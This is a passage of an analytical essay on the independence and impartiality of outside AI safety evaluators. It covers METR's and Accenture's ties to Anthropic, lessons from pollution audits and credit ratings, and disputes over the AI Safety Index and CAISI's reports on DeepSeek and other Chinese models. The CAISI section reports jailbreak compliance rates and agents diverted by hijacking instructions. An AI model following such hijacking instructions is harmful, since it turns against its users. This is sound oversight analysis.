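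A company has good reason to act on expectations, because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them. If it waits for a clear trend, it may strengthen its safeguards too late. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast, and the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when.

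Thresholds that count expected progress also make companies harder to compare. A rival that counts only observed progress could be improving its models as quickly as Anthropic and still truthfully report that it had not crossed its threshold. If buyers or regulators held Anthropic's announcement against it, they would penalise the company that gave the earlier warning and give other developers a reason to word their thresholds more narrowly.

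An auditor can reduce this problem by reporting the underlying estimate as well as the verdict, and then applying several definitions to it. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic, Rodriguez reports. Suppose progress was exactly twice as fast as the baseline, so that AI was responsible for 0.8 of the extra 1.0:

| Wording of the threshold | Result on the same estimate |
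|---|---|
| Progress doubles, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part (the central test in Anthropic's policy) | Reached |
| AI alone doubles the pace (invented) | Not reached; AI brings it to 1.8 times the baseline |
| Progress triples for any reason (invented) | Not reached, except at the top of METR's range |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the October assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Under either of the invented wordings, she could have accepted every number in the assessment and concluded that it had not. An auditor who wants to compare Anthropic with OpenAI or Google DeepMind would need to estimate the pace of progress at each company from the same baseline before looking at where each had set its threshold.

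## Independence: who pays, appoints and employs the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer can favour it without lying. When the evidence is as uncertain as it was on the speed-up at Anthropic, an auditor can defend either a mild or a harsh verdict, and may choose the mild one for fear of losing a client or a friend. Dependence does the most damage where the evidence is weak or the codebook leaves room for judgement, as it often does for severity.

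Auditors can be independent of a developer in one respect and dependent in another. METR takes no money from AI companies but shares an office with some of their staff. Accenture takes money from Anthropic but is presumably large enough to survive losing the contract. Examining each tie is therefore more useful than labelling an auditor "independent" or not.

### How ties can bend a label

The most obvious tie between an auditor and a developer is the fee. Even if the contract guarantees payment whatever the auditor finds, an auditor that gives a harsh label may lose the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor about to publish an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" An auditor with that worry might rate a serious incident as moderate, accept a weak explanation for a bad test result,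 or drop a test that the company dislikes, though it probably wouldn't invent a result.

Free use of a developer's models can have the same effect. METR has disclosed that receiving free computing power and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR reported. Evaluators need a lot of computing power. If a company withdrew these benefits, METR would have to pay for its own computing and could not test that company's models before release.

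A developer that chooses its own auditor can get a favourable label without pressuring anyone. Suppose three out of ten honest evaluators would judge a borderline model to be below a danger threshold. If the developer knows their earlier work well enough to pick one of those three, the public gets a sincere verdict that most of the field would reject. Disclosing the fee would not reveal the problem. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that experts are concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI having this power to choose their auditors.

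A developer still decides how much access an evaluator gets after appointing it. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and SecureBio began in the lowest, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review. SecureBio may well ignore that prospect while it assesses Anthropic, but Anthropic is also assessing SecureBio.

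Precautions against leaks could make evaluators still more dependent on developers. Reuters reports that negotiators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but could leave a small evaluator with only one developer to work for. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list reliance on regular contracts from a single company as a threat to an assessor's independence.

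They also warn about other business between the auditor and the company. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from it and ignored signs of fraud. The audit fee was only part of what Andersen could lose by upsetting Enron.

Individual raters can have a financial stake in the developers they classify. Evaluators recruit some of their technical staff from AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees usually cannot sell their shares until after a certain period. A harsh label could therefore cost the rater money. Staff may also move from evaluators to developers, and a rater who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to embarrass it.

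Friendships are harder to record on a disclosure form. A rater may trust a friend's account of an incident more readily, or hesitate to write that a friend's team was careless. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges points out that accountants generally count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

### METR's donors and personal ties

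METR is unusual in reportedly taking no fees from the AI companies it works with. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. CNBC reports that it accepted no payment from OpenAI for helping to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Tom's Guide reports that it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic.

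METR's money comes from donors. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years, but the increase should make METR better able to withstand a dispute with any one company. METR is still small, with fewer than 50 full-time staff.

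METR has closer personal ties to AI companies. It works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories, and it disclosed that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Since October, six METR employees have had office space and hardware at Anthropic. Embedded evaluators need to be near the people they examine, but daily contact is likely to create more friendships.

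METR's conflict-of-interest policy has staff write down their potential conflicts and how the people concerned contributed to an assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all of this would trust the result materially less. The test is sensible, but its weakness is that METR applies it to itself.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many evaluators would fail a test of independence. He writes that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He also writes that much of the money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made catastrophic risk from AI one of its main causes. He gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy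 before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an evaluator of oil companies called "Cleaner Futures" if its money came from a charity with similar links to BP and Shell.

Gyges reaches a similar conclusion about METR and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

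These critics have shown that the ties exist, but that doesn't prove METR softened a finding. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence in one review and questioned the company's verdict on a threshold in another, which a captured auditor would have been unlikely to do. Still, METR could have been lenient elsewhere, and nobody knows what an evaluator without ties would have concluded from the same evidence.

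Donors could push an auditor in either direction. Those who own shares in an AI company may prefer a reassuring report, while those who give money because they fear an AI catastrophe may prefer an alarming one. Bak-Coleman, who regards claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as the work of cranks, has reason to worry about both. An auditor should therefore disclose what its major donors own and what they campaign for.

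### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations. Under a partnership announced on 18 September, Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, tests Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

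The fee may matter less than the other business between Accenture and Anthropic. The two companies run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and they work together to promote Anthropic's AI tools to large organisations. If Faculty found Claude unsafe in an ordinary office, it would undermine a product that its parent company, Accenture, helps to sell. This resembles Andersen's position at Enron, although nobody has shown that Accenture has behaved as Andersen did.

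Anthropic presented Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage, and it may be one. But neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict of interest. When NPR asked about it, Accenture referred it to the press releases and Anthropic did not respond.

Anthropic was more open about the fee. It said it was funding the work directly because the work was important and urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that it was odd for a company to announce an arrangement and its shortcomings together. The admission is useful, but it will not protect Faculty's judgement while Anthropic funds the work directly.

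### The evaluators' open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. Besides the conditions on ownership, editorial control and payment, the signatories wrote that embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the AI companies, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

Signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want each company to embed several evaluators and let them report how their conclusions differ, which would make it harder for the company to pick one lenient auditor. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had already cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. The letter also sets the condition that evaluators be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and have funding they can count on even after they publish unflattering findings.

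The letter is less strict about other ties. A developer could still pay a flat fee and provide free computing, and evaluators could still hire its former staff, provided they disclosed and mitigated any conflicts. The ban on payments that depend on findings also doesn't prevent the more likely problem, that a developer pays in full for a harsh report and then hires another evaluator. Secure funding would solve this, but the letter does not specify who should provide it.

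The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Yejin Choi and Arvind Narayanan, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Others lead or work for evaluators, such as Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio. All signed in a personal capacity, but the evaluators could gain from a rule that excludes large consultancies. The rule is still reasonable, given what happened at Enron, and many of the academics had much less to gain from it.

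Anthropic came closest to replying four weeks later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on how much of its income, or of Faculty's, comes from Anthropic. OpenAI said in September that laboratories and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest, which is a weaker commitment than avoiding them.

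### Evidence from pollution audits and credit ratings

The best evidence that payment and appointment affect an auditor's labels comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the regulator.

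About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The old system often produced false labels. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors wrote down whatever was needed to pass.

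Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that their incentives, rather than their competence or character, caused much of the false reporting.

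The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Central payment without repeat measurements might have achieved much less. The Gujarat results do not support an arrangement in which an AI company pays into a pool but still chooses its evaluator.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and their ratings provide evidence about auditors with well-known reputations to protect. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors for corporate ratings until 1974, when it switched to charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch.

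Before 1974, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterwards its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds with larger expected fees or lower credit quality, where an agency had more to gain from being generous. Other changes at Standard & Poor's could have contributed, since this was not a randomised experiment. But the comparison with Moody's accounts for changes that affected both agencies, such as a recession, and the pattern across bonds is what we would expect if fees influenced the ratings.

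#### How far the evidence applies to AI

Both studies suggest that professional standards and concern for reputation are weak protection when the audited company pays the auditor, which is a good reason to be cautious about Accenture. The findings apply less directly to METR, which already takes no fees. Neither study tested the effect of friendships or donors.

The Gujarat remedy would be difficult to copy in full. Random assignment works when auditors are interchangeable, as they are for chimney sampling, which any competent technician can do. AI evaluation has only a few dozen organisations, and they specialise. A lottery across the whole field would be impartial, but the audits would be useless if it assigned SecureBio to examine a model's internal workings and Goodfire to test its knowledge of viruses. A central body could draw lots among the qualified evaluators for each subject, although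 some subjects may have only two or three.

Repeat measurements are also harder in AI audits than in pollution audits, where a second technician can measure the same chimney a few days later. A second evaluator can rerun a benchmark but cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe. Re-checks would therefore work best for narrow factual claims, such as how often a model completed a hacking task.

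Gujarat also had a regulator that could require audits and punish polluters, which gave the plants a reason to clean up once auditors told the truth. AI developers mostly volunteer for evaluation, so a developer could withdraw if it disliked its assigned evaluator. Random assignment would need legal backing, or at least a commitment that companies could not easily abandon.

The credit-rating comparison would be easier to imitate. An evaluator that Anthropic pays and one that it does not pay could separately answer the same question about the same model. A single comparison would prove little, because the evaluators might differ in skill or access, but a consistent gap across many models could reveal the sort of leniency that Jiang, Stanford and Xie found.

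### Who else could pay

Every auditor needs money from somewhere, so a new funding model replaces one dependence with another:

| Who pays | Whom the auditor depends on | How its labels might be biased |
|---|---|---|
| The audited developer | The company it classifies | Leniently, above all in borderline cases |
| A pool funded by developers | The pool's managers, and the largest contributors if they can leave | Leniently towards the industry as a whole |
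| Government | Ministers and legislators | Towards current policy, whether that favours growth or restriction |
| Philanthropy | A few donors | Either way, depending on the donors' investments and beliefs |
| Insurers | Companies that sell cover to developers | Towards the harms that insurers pay for |

Koivula and Tlaie have the most detailed proposal for a pooled fund. Developers would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which in 2025 would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. At that rate, the fund would need contributions on $142 billion of spending to match METR's $71 million in commitments. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to rotate between companies after a set period.

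The fund's independence would depend on its rules. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the first money. If the Forum also influenced which assessors qualified and which methods they could use, developers would still have control, but collectively rather than individually. If contributions were voluntary, a large company could also threaten to leave after a bad report, a threat that a compulsory levy would remove.

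Governments can compel payment, and their institutes can work without fees from developers. But officials may want the industry to grow, or to restrict a particular company. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he does not want to impede the industry. A government evaluator whose budget depended on his administration might hesitate to issue a label that would delay a major release.

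Licensing private evaluators is a partial alternative. In July 2026, US representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create government-licensed "independent verification organizations". Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom helped draft it, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on laboratories for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licensed auditor that did so could lose its licence, but it would still have a reason to be lenient if the developer selects and pays it.

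Philanthropy allowed METR to refuse fees, and no other source of funding has yet done as much for non-profit evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. A donor whose interests change could force an evaluator to close, just as an angry client could. Evaluators are safer with several donors who have different interests and make long commitments than with a single donor or annual grants.

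Insurers have the most direct interest in accurate labels because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. The German inspection bodies known as TÜV began with an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. Unlike a boiler explosion, which was local, an AI failure could affect many policyholders at once and cost more than an insurer could pay. An insurer would also have little reason to fund research into harms that its policies exclude. Koivula and Tlaie conclude that governments would first need liability laws that make clear who pays for the damage.

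A mixture of funders seems safer than any single one. If a state institute, a donor-funded non-profit and a paid consultancy all gave a model the same label, bias from funding could explain their agreement only if three different pressures had pushed in the same direction. That benefit disappears if all three rely on the same developer for access, or if their staff all came from the same few laboratories.

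### Can evaluators have expertise without ties?

Defenders of current arrangements can point out that strict independence rules might exclude nearly everyone qualified to do the work. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. Excluding evaluators with such connections could avoid a possible bias but make mistakes more likely, because an evaluator without them might miss a flaw that a former insider would spot at once.

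The objection is strong against a ban on everyone who has ever worked for a developer, but much weaker against rules for particular ties. Nobody needs shares in Anthropic to understand its models, and a specialist with friends at Anthropic can still be the right person to examine Google. Former employees are not always lenient. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and called for legal mandates. A former employee may also be too harsh on an old employer or its rivals, which is another reason to record the tie.

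Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. In a small field, a year's wait could exclude one of the very few people who understand a new type of model. An evaluator could still use some of that expertise by letting someone who recently left a company explain its systems while somebody else decides on the label. METR's policy of recording how staff with conflicts of interest contributed would then be useful, because readers could tell whether such a person had explained a training process or judged its safety.

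Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, noted that academics, government agencies and civil society can also act as evaluators. They may need training and more time than a former insider would. Funders who want independent evaluators in five years could pay for that training now and, in the meantime, pair outsiders with the experts whose ties to developers are hardest to avoid.

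## Neutrality: when unequal treatment is a double standard

An auditor with no financial or personal ties to developers can still treat them unequally. The invented auditor Birch did so with a scoring rule that counted only companies' English-language safety documents. Companies that receive poor labels often complain of a double standard, and some are right. But a gap between two companies' labels does not prove a double standard, because one company may have done worse.

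### Neutrality and impartiality

An auditor can favour a company by taking its side in a dispute or by judging its cases more leniently than other companies'. The Red Cross has a separate principle against each. ICRC's *The Fundamental Principles of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement* (2015) gives the official definitions. Neutrality means not taking sides in hostilities or joining political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. Impartiality means not discriminating by nationality, race, belief, class or opinion, and helping people according to need alone, starting with the most urgent cases.

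*Neutrality and Impartiality* (2010) notes that people often confuse the two principles. An army doctor who treats the wounded of both armies strictly by the severity of their injuries is impartial but not neutral, because the doctor serves one side. A charity that takes no side in the war is neutral, but it isn't impartial if it treats officers before ordinary soldiers.

The practical purpose of neutrality is to keep the confidence of all sides so that they let aid workers through. In *Interview with Nils Melzer*, Melzer, a director at the International Committee of the Red Cross, denies that neutrality means moral indifference about the cause of a conflict. Neutrality can still anger people. When the committee sent delegates to both sides of the 1864 war between Denmark and the Austro-Prussian forces, the Danish press wrote that it should have condemned the aggression instead.

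Impartiality matters more for whether an auditor's labels are right, and neutrality matters more for whether companies will accept them. A group that campaigns for stricter AI laws has taken a side, but it may still grade every company on the same evidence. Readers can find out only by looking at how it handled particular cases.

### The argument from double standards

An accusation of a double standard makes three claims about a pair of cases, and an auditor can answer it by refuting any of them:

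| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The cases are alike in every respect relevant to the classification | A difference that the codebook treats as relevant, such as one incident injuring people and the other only deleting files |
| The auditor labelled them differently | Evidence that the labels mean the same thing, or that they answer different questions |
| Nothing in the evidence or the purpose of the classification explains the difference | Better evidence for one case than for the other, or a purpose that requires separate treatment |

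Most disputes about double standards are over which similarities and differences between cases are relevant. Any two cases have some of each, so both the auditor and its accuser can always find something to cite. They should use the codebook to settle the dispute, provided that the auditor wrote it before seeing the cases. If an auditor defends a label by citing a difference that the codebook does not mention, it should add that difference to the codebook as a rule and apply the rule to everyone else's cases too.

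A single pair of cases is weak evidence of a double standard. The two experts in MIT's pilot study often disagreed about severity, so two nearly identical incidents could easily get different ratings by accident. An accuser needs a pattern of differences that favour the same party. Errors that hurt every company equally are a sign of poor work, not of a double standard.

Companies also make the opposite complaint, that an auditor applied the same rule to cases that were different. Mistral made this complaint about the AI Safety Index.

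### Mistral and open models

Mistral, a French developer, came last in the July 2026 index. The company told AFP that the index's framework did not suit its approach, according to the report carried by NDTV. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that the company had not answered its survey.

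The best case for Mistral is that makers of open models, which people can download, tend to score badly on some indicators however carefully they work. One indicator measures whether a developer prevents fine-tuning, which is further training by users, from disabling a model's safeguards. A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse or inspect a customer's fine-tuning, but a company that releases its model for download has little control over what people do with it on their own computers. Another indicator covers watermarks, which are also harder to protect once users can alter the software.

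The institute can reply that the risk is real. If anybody can remove a model's safeguards, a safety index should record that, and the developer chose to release the model in that form. Most of the index is also unrelated to openness. Mistral got an F for its safety framework and for governance, and it could publish a risk plan or a whistleblowing policy without changing how it releases models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also make open models, and they ranked fifth and sixth.

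As a rough test of the objection, if the institute had dropped the whole current-harms domain, which contains the indicators on fine-tuning and watermarks, the published scores imply that Mistral would have risen to eighth at best and still failed. Its objection is reasonable for a few indicators but does not explain its grade.

Part of the disagreement comes from using one grade to measure both how dangerous a product could be if misused and how careful the company is. Removable safeguards should count against the product when a buyer wants to know the danger. To judge the company's care, an auditor should compare Mistral with what a careful maker of open models could do. Separate grades would let Mistral contest its grade for care without disputing its grade for danger.

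### Chinese developers and binding rules

Five of the index's ten indicators of information sharing reward voluntary acts, such as reporting to the G7's Hiroshima process, signing the EU's code of practice and answering the institute's own survey. Chinese developers have less reason to make voluntary promises to foreign bodies, since they work under binding national laws and local regulations, and China does not belong to the G7 or the EU. An auditor who counts these acts could therefore mistake a difference between legal systems for a difference in safety.

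The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for this. For each domain, it gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws, standards and official guidance, so they would not judge Chinese companies by American and European habits. It also gave them the relevant parts of the EU code and laws in California, New York and Illinois. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, is a professor at Renmin University and heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

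The results suggest that reviewers took the Chinese rules into account but disliked companies' reliance on them. The index attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. It calls leaving existential risk entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

Chinese developers could answer that a binding rule protects the public better than a pledge. The four highest-ranked companies have all weakened their pledges to pause development, but a company cannot weaken a law. The institute's best reply is that the existence of a law does not show that companies follow it, and that outsiders cannot check when companies publish little. A law might also address different risks than a pledge does. Rules about political content, for instance, would not stop a model from helping with a cyberattack.

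The dispute depends on what the grade is for. If two companies run the same safety test, one because a law requires it and the other by choice, users are equally safe. A safety rating should give both companies the same credit, but a leadership rating could fairly give more to the company that chose to run the test. The index is presented as a measure of safety practices, but its comments on Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud fit a measure of leadership better.

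The grades do not show a uniform penalty for Chinese companies. Z.ai finished above the American company xAI, and DeepSeek finished eighth. The AFP report swapped the two Chinese companies, placing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. That error could lead customers to avoid Z.ai even though the auditor made no mistake.

### The US government's evaluations of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, has faced a stronger accusation. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common "jailbreak" (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow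 malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task, and DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

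CAISI is not neutral in the Red Cross sense. The president's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and it describes itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. That mandate explains why it studies DeepSeek so closely. Whether CAISI is impartial is a separate question, which depends on whether it tests DeepSeek the same way as other developers.

#### The charges against the DeepSeek report

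In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the report a "political hit piece". He makes "uncensored" open models, so he has a stake in the dispute, but several of his charges are specific enough to check.

He objected that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Llama and Mistral's models, which also tend to have fewer layers of protection than closed ones. This is partly wrong, because one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open. But CAISI's announcement gives only a combined jailbreaking figure for the American models. Hartford claims that gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak. If gpt-oss did as badly as DeepSeek, the cause would be openness or less safety training, and the contrast between American and "adversary" AI would be misleading.

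Hartford also complained that CAISI looked for Chinese bias but never for American bias. CAISI did put the same questions to American models, including GPT-5 in its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In that evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Every model got the same questions, but they concerned only the Chinese government, so a model that repeated every White House claim could still get a perfect score. The test supports the label "repeats Chinese government claims", but it cannot show which country's models are more politically biased overall.

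His complaint about private benchmarks is harder to settle. Keeping a test private stops developers from training their models on it, but also stops outsiders from checking it for unfair questions. The choice of tests made a large difference to the rating of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) evaluated in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which would rule out picking them because their results favoured American models. An evaluator from a country with no major AI developer could check the private tests for other kinds of bias under a confidentiality agreement.

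#### Findings in favour of Chinese models

Several findings in CAISI's later reports favored Chinese companies. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open model at its release and found that no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it. CAISI also used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower. An evaluator determined to make Chinese models look bad would probably have left these out.

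In the safeguard tests for the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI treated the models differently in an important way. It reached the American models through cloud services, with the protections that ordinary customers get. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to the service it offers. CAISI disclosed this and warned that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results. The difference is fair for a business that plans to download the model, because it would get what CAISI tested. For someone choosing between Z.ai's service and OpenAI's, the tests were not equivalent, because they included OpenAI's protections but not any that Z.ai may add.

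The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also questioned CAISI's account of the trend, suggesting that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It contrasted the widening gap CAISI reported with an independent index from Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stayed roughly constant. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. These three estimates use different tests and cover different groups of models, so they could disagree without any bias.

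In July 2026 the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2% on a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. Britain's involvement makes it less likely that American policy alone shaped these results. But Britain is an American ally and the two institutes worked together, so separate tests by a less closely aligned country would be stronger evidence.

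#### How politicians used the findings

In 2025, American politicians used evidence that DeepSeek's models were weak and insecure to argue for restrictions. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee warned against dependence on Chinese models, citing a government finding that Z.ai's newest model was the most cyber-capable open model yet. Both arguments can be sound, because an insecure model endangers its user and a capable one can endanger other people. But if a politician would have drawn the same conclusion from any result, the evaluation did not persuade them.

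CAISI cannot control what Congress does with its reports, and has limited control over its own position. A letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* story about the White House reining in CAISI. An evaluator in that position may find it hard to publish a result that embarrasses the administration.

China's government has also alleged a double standard, over a different American finding. In September 2026, US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). China's Commerce Ministry answered that companies everywhere do this, including American ones, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). But the agencies had already said that the Chinese companies gained unauthorised access and broke the American companies' terms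 of use, which is a relevant difference. To support its accusation, the ministry would need to show that American companies had also done this and that the agencies had ignored it.

### Raters that campaign

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies and also campaigns to change what they do. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. One of the indicators it uses to grade companies is whether they have endorsed that statement.

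This indicator measures whether a company agrees with the institute. A company could develop its models carefully and still think a ban would be a mistake, perhaps because it expects less careful rivals to ignore the ban. If reviewers weighted the information-sharing indicators equally, endorsing the statement would count as much as answering the survey. If no company endorsed the statement, the indicator lowered every grade without changing the ranking.

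Some of the reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The institute chose its reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but it evidently does not count a public position on AI policy as a conflict.

The institute has a good defence. People who worry about a danger are often the only ones willing to spend years documenting it, and the institute is open about its aims. It publishes its evidence, so critics can check whether a reviewer ignored something. The policies it favours also don't explain the ranking very well, since Anthropic came first even though the panel criticised its military work and its retreat from a promise to pause.

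A campaigner's views are more likely to affect the level of the grades than the ranking. Reviewers who think the whole industry is reckless may mark every company down, and low grades for every company support the case for regulation. No company got more than a C+, and a panel of AI enthusiasts might have given Anthropic a B+ on the same evidence while keeping it in first place. The index is therefore probably more reliable on which company is ahead than on whether any company is good enough. The institute could reduce the problem by listing companies' policy positions separately from the grade and not counting them towards it.

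### The UN list of parties that harm children

The United Nations provides the clearest example of a label that changed under pressure. The Secretary-General's annual report on children and armed conflict lists armed forces and groups that commit grave violations such as killing children or attacking schools. In June 2016, Ban Ki-moon's report listed the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen and attributed to it about 60% of the child casualties that the UN had verified there in 2015.

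Within days, Ban took the coalition off the list until the UN and the coalition had reviewed the cases together. He then said publicly that he had to consider the prospect that millions of other children would be harmed if countries stopped funding UN programmes. Saudi Arabia's ambassador to the UN denied making threats and said the casualty figures were greatly exaggerated.

This case meets the conditions for a double standard unusually well. Other parties to the same war, including the Houthi rebels, stayed on the list. Saudi Arabia's criticism of the figures could have justified removing the coalition if a review had confirmed it, but Ban removed the coalition before the review. The reason he gave was about money for other programmes, which had no bearing on whether the coalition had killed children.

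Ban may still have made the better choice for children. If the threat was real, keeping the accurate label could have led to more deaths than it prevented. But readers of the list could not tell that the coalition was missing for this reason, so the list stopped being a reliable guide to who had harmed children. Ban could have avoided some of this damage by leaving the coalition on the list with a note that the figures were under review.

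The coalition returned to the list in 2017, in a separate section for parties that had taken steps to protect children. Ban's successor, António Guterres, took the coalition off the list in 2020, citing a sustained fall in child casualties from air strikes. Human rights groups objected that the coalition was still killing children. But this time the UN gave a reason related to the purpose of the list, and outsiders could dispute whether the fall was large enough.

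The official who decided on the label also had to raise money for the UN's other work. A government AI institute could face a similar conflict if its minister also had to attract investment from the companies it tests.

### How to measure bias

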